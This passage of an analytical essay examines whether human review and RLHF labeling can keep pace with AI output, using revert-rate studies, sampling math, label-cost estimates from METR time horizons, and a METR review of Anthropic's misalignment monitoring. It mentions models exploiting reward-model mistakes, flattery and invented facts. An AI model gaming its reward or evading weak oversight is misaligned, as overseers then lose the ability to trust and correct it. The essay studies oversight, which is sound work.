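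In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The number of comments per line was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, since reviewers may have less to say about cleaner code or may let an AI reviewer raise the routine points first.

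*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side, despite its title. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, but the share later reverted (undone) did not rise. If the extra volume had overwhelmed reviewers, they would probably have let more bad changes through, and colleagues would have undone more of them.

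But the revert rate is a weak measure of quality, because a flawed change is reverted only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4% of changes are badly flawed and colleagues revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If the flawed share doubles to 8% but busier colleagues revert only a quarter of the flawed changes, the rate is still 2%. Overloaded colleagues can both let more flaws through and notice fewer of them afterwards.

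A steady revert rate also means twice as many reverts when the number of changes doubles. The order to double output may have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller changes, each less likely to cause trouble, and a hidden security hole may never lead to a revert. Still, if review had collapsed, something would probably have broken visibly, so the study is some evidence that a firm can double its output without review collapsing.

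### Checking every output or labeling a sample

The studies of science and software are about work that people have to review piece by piece as it comes in. RLHF needs only a sample of labeled outputs, so it helps to separate two ratios:

- The review ratio is the cost of checking every output in use, divided by the cost of producing those outputs.
- The labeling ratio is the cost of all the labels that training needs, divided by the developer's budget for building the model.

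If people use a chatbot ten times as much, checking every answer takes ten times as much work, but labeling the training data takes the same amount as before.

The review ratio can also rise without checking getting any harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. If a researcher spends two hours a day checking the results, at $150 an hour, the ratio is 300 to 2,400, or 0.125. If the same agent work cost $240, the ratio would be 1.25, even though the checks would take just as long and catch just as much. The lower price causes trouble only if the researcher responds by ordering more work than anyone can read. That seems likely, since median daily usage at OpenAI had grown by 62% in a month.

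The objection to RLHF is that a reward model learns only from what raters noticed. That objection depends on the total cost of labeling, which is the number of labels needed times the cost of each label, and not on the cost of producing the outputs.

Bodkin and colleagues themselves recommend sampling to deal with high volume. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors pick a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can.

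Random sampling can find common flaws with few checks, but rare flaws take many more. If 1% of a model's outputs share a flaw that a careful check always catches, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, whether the model produces a million outputs or a billion. For a flaw in one output per million, the same chance takes about three million checks. The flaws that cast doubt on the easy-verification explanation, such as flattery and invented facts, are common, unlike a single planted backdoor.

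Making outputs easier to produce can still affect training, because the training algorithm can then try more of them against a reward model trained on the same labels. Suppose one output in 10,000 exploits a mistake in the reward model. A hundred attempts have about a 1% chance of including such an output, but 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include one, and training will then reinforce it. Labels that were accurate enough when outputs were harder to produce may therefore be too inaccurate now.

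Unreviewed work can also get into training directly. OpenAI's goblins spread partly because the company reused a model's outputs as training examples. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in AI-written research code can end up in the models trained with it, and that removing them then requires expensive retraining. If an agent writes a faulty program for grading answers and a busy engineer approves it after a quick look, that program may then score millions of attempts. When a company's models help build their successors, some of the work its engineers have to review is part of the training process, so the two ratios are harder to separate.

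### What would labels for day-long tasks cost?

Even if the developer needs to label only a sample, each label may become more expensive as the work gets longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this length as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year.

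Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do it, reviewers earn $150 an hour, and a developer wants 100,000 labels, all for tasks at the limit of what its model can do. The table applies these assumptions to METR's estimates. The estimates for the older models come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Time horizon | Time to check | Cost per label | Cost of 100,000 labels |
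|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds | 7.5 seconds | $0.31 | $31,000 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 1 minute | $2.50 | $250,000 |
| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | $25 | $2.5 million |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours | 45 minutes | $113 | $11 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 3 hours | $450 | $45 million |
| Best public model (November 2026) | 27 hours | 6.75 hours | about $1,000 | about $100 million |
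| One year later, at the same pace | 270 hours | 68 hours | about $10,000 | about $1 billion |

In every row, checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, so Leike's principle that judging is easier than producing holds throughout. But the time needed to check grows more than 3,000-fold between GPT-3.5 and the best model of November 2026. A hurried rater could have checked GPT-3.5's work in seconds, but could not check the later model's work that quickly.

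A developer could probably pay the bill in the last row. It equals what a leading AI company reportedly spends on all its human data in a year, and about 5% of OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026. After another year of growth at the same pace, the bill would be $10 billion.

If the number of labels needed falls tenfold each year, the bill stays at $100 million. But that leaves 10,000 labels after one year, 1,000 after two and 100 after three, and such a decline can't continue for long. If the developer triples its spending on labels every year, the number of labels has to fall by only about 70% a year.

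The wait for reviews could also become a problem. After two years, tasks would take a person about 2,700 hours to do and one reviewer about 17 weeks to check. In that time, the length of task that models can handle would double again. Several reviewers could divide the work if they could judge its parts separately.

### How solid are the assumptions?

METR's estimates are uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a label could cost anywhere from $188 to $2,475. The pace of growth may also change. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. If growth returned to threefold a year, the post's figure for the years before 2024, the bill after one year would be $300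 million instead of $1 billion.

Models also seem to handle only much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a time horizon of around three hours on these tasks. At that length, 100,000 labels would cost only $11 million. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

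But real tasks are getting longer too. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length they could handle at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months. At that pace, the cost of a label would still more than triple in a year.

The cost depends heavily on the assumption that checking takes a quarter of the time, which is a guess. At the ratio Leike gave for peer review, a reviewer would need about 19 minutes for a 27-hour task, and 100,000 labels would cost $5 million. If the only reliable check is to redo the work, as Osano thinks may be true for some mathematics, the same labels would cost $405 million. A brief look is probably not enough for today's agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that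 seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

The ratio of checking to producing could also rise as tasks get longer. A project with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that might conflict, while one with 100 parts has 4,950. A reviewer who had to check every pair would need about 110 times as long for a project ten times the size. Good engineers design projects so that most parts don't affect one another, and a developer could reward models for doing the same.

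The number of labels training will need is even less certain. Larger models needed fewer labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, but those used short yes-or-no questions. A single verdict on 27 hours of work provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show which of several hundred decisions was bad, so longer tasks might require more labels. But a reviewer who spends nearly seven hours on the work could mark 50 steps separately, which would lower the cost to about $20 per judgment.

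A developer might also need far fewer labels for long tasks. It could buy 90,000 five-minute labels from ordinary raters at $30 an hour, or $2.50 each, and 10,000 labels for 27-hour tasks from the $150-an-hour reviewers, for a little over $10 million in total. This works if what the model learns from short tasks, such as admitting that it doesn't know something, carries over to long ones. It won't fix flaws that appear only in long tasks unless the 10,000 expensive labels are enough to correct them.

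### What if a program does the checking?

The weakest step in the example is inferring the cost of a human check from the length of a task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that all the tasks in its original test suite are "automatically scorable". The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. So the calculation takes a task length measured where programs can do the checking and multiplies it by the cost of human checking.

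Mathematical proof is the extreme case. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read the long version. But the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people need only confirm that the statement it proves really is the Riemann hypothesis. That takes the same effort however long the proof is.

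Most software is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than an essay. A program can confirm that the code passes its tests, but somebody still has to judge whether the tests cover what users need. Suppose that automatic tests and AI assistance do 90% of the reviewer's work on a 27-hour task, so that the label costs $100 instead of $1,000. If tasks keep getting ten times longer every year, a label will cost $1,000 again a year later, unless the share of the work that people must check keeps shrinking.

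Models are weaker at work that only people can judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

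If models can't yet do day-long tasks that require judgment, developers have less need for $1,000 labels to train them, which lowers labeling costs. But models could be lagging on these tasks because costly checking is already holding training back. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in math and coding, where programs can check the answers, and it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Judgment may also be harder to learn even with perfect labels. Developers could test these explanations by buying careful expert labels for a single judgment task, such as designing evaluations, and seeing whether models catch up.

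### Is a well-funded developer's oversight good enough?

Money may not be enough to fix oversight, since even one of the richest developers seems to lack convincing evidence that its oversight works. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in an internal risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In METR's October review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

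This fits the degradation view rather well. Reassurance based on limited abilities becomes less valuable as abilities grow, and by METR's own measurements they are growing fast. But a company can also improve weak monitoring, and the review doesn't show that Anthropic tried better methods and they failed. Developers can shift effort into this work when they want to. At OpenAI, recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, although the increase sped up only after a serious incident in July.

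The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but removed nothing. The review covers how a company assesses and monitors its models, not the labels it trains them on, so it is weak evidence about whether raters' judgments are getting worse. A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the weaknesses that Jurkovic and colleagues found. Anthropic may have spent too little of its money on oversight, or it may not yet know which methods would work.
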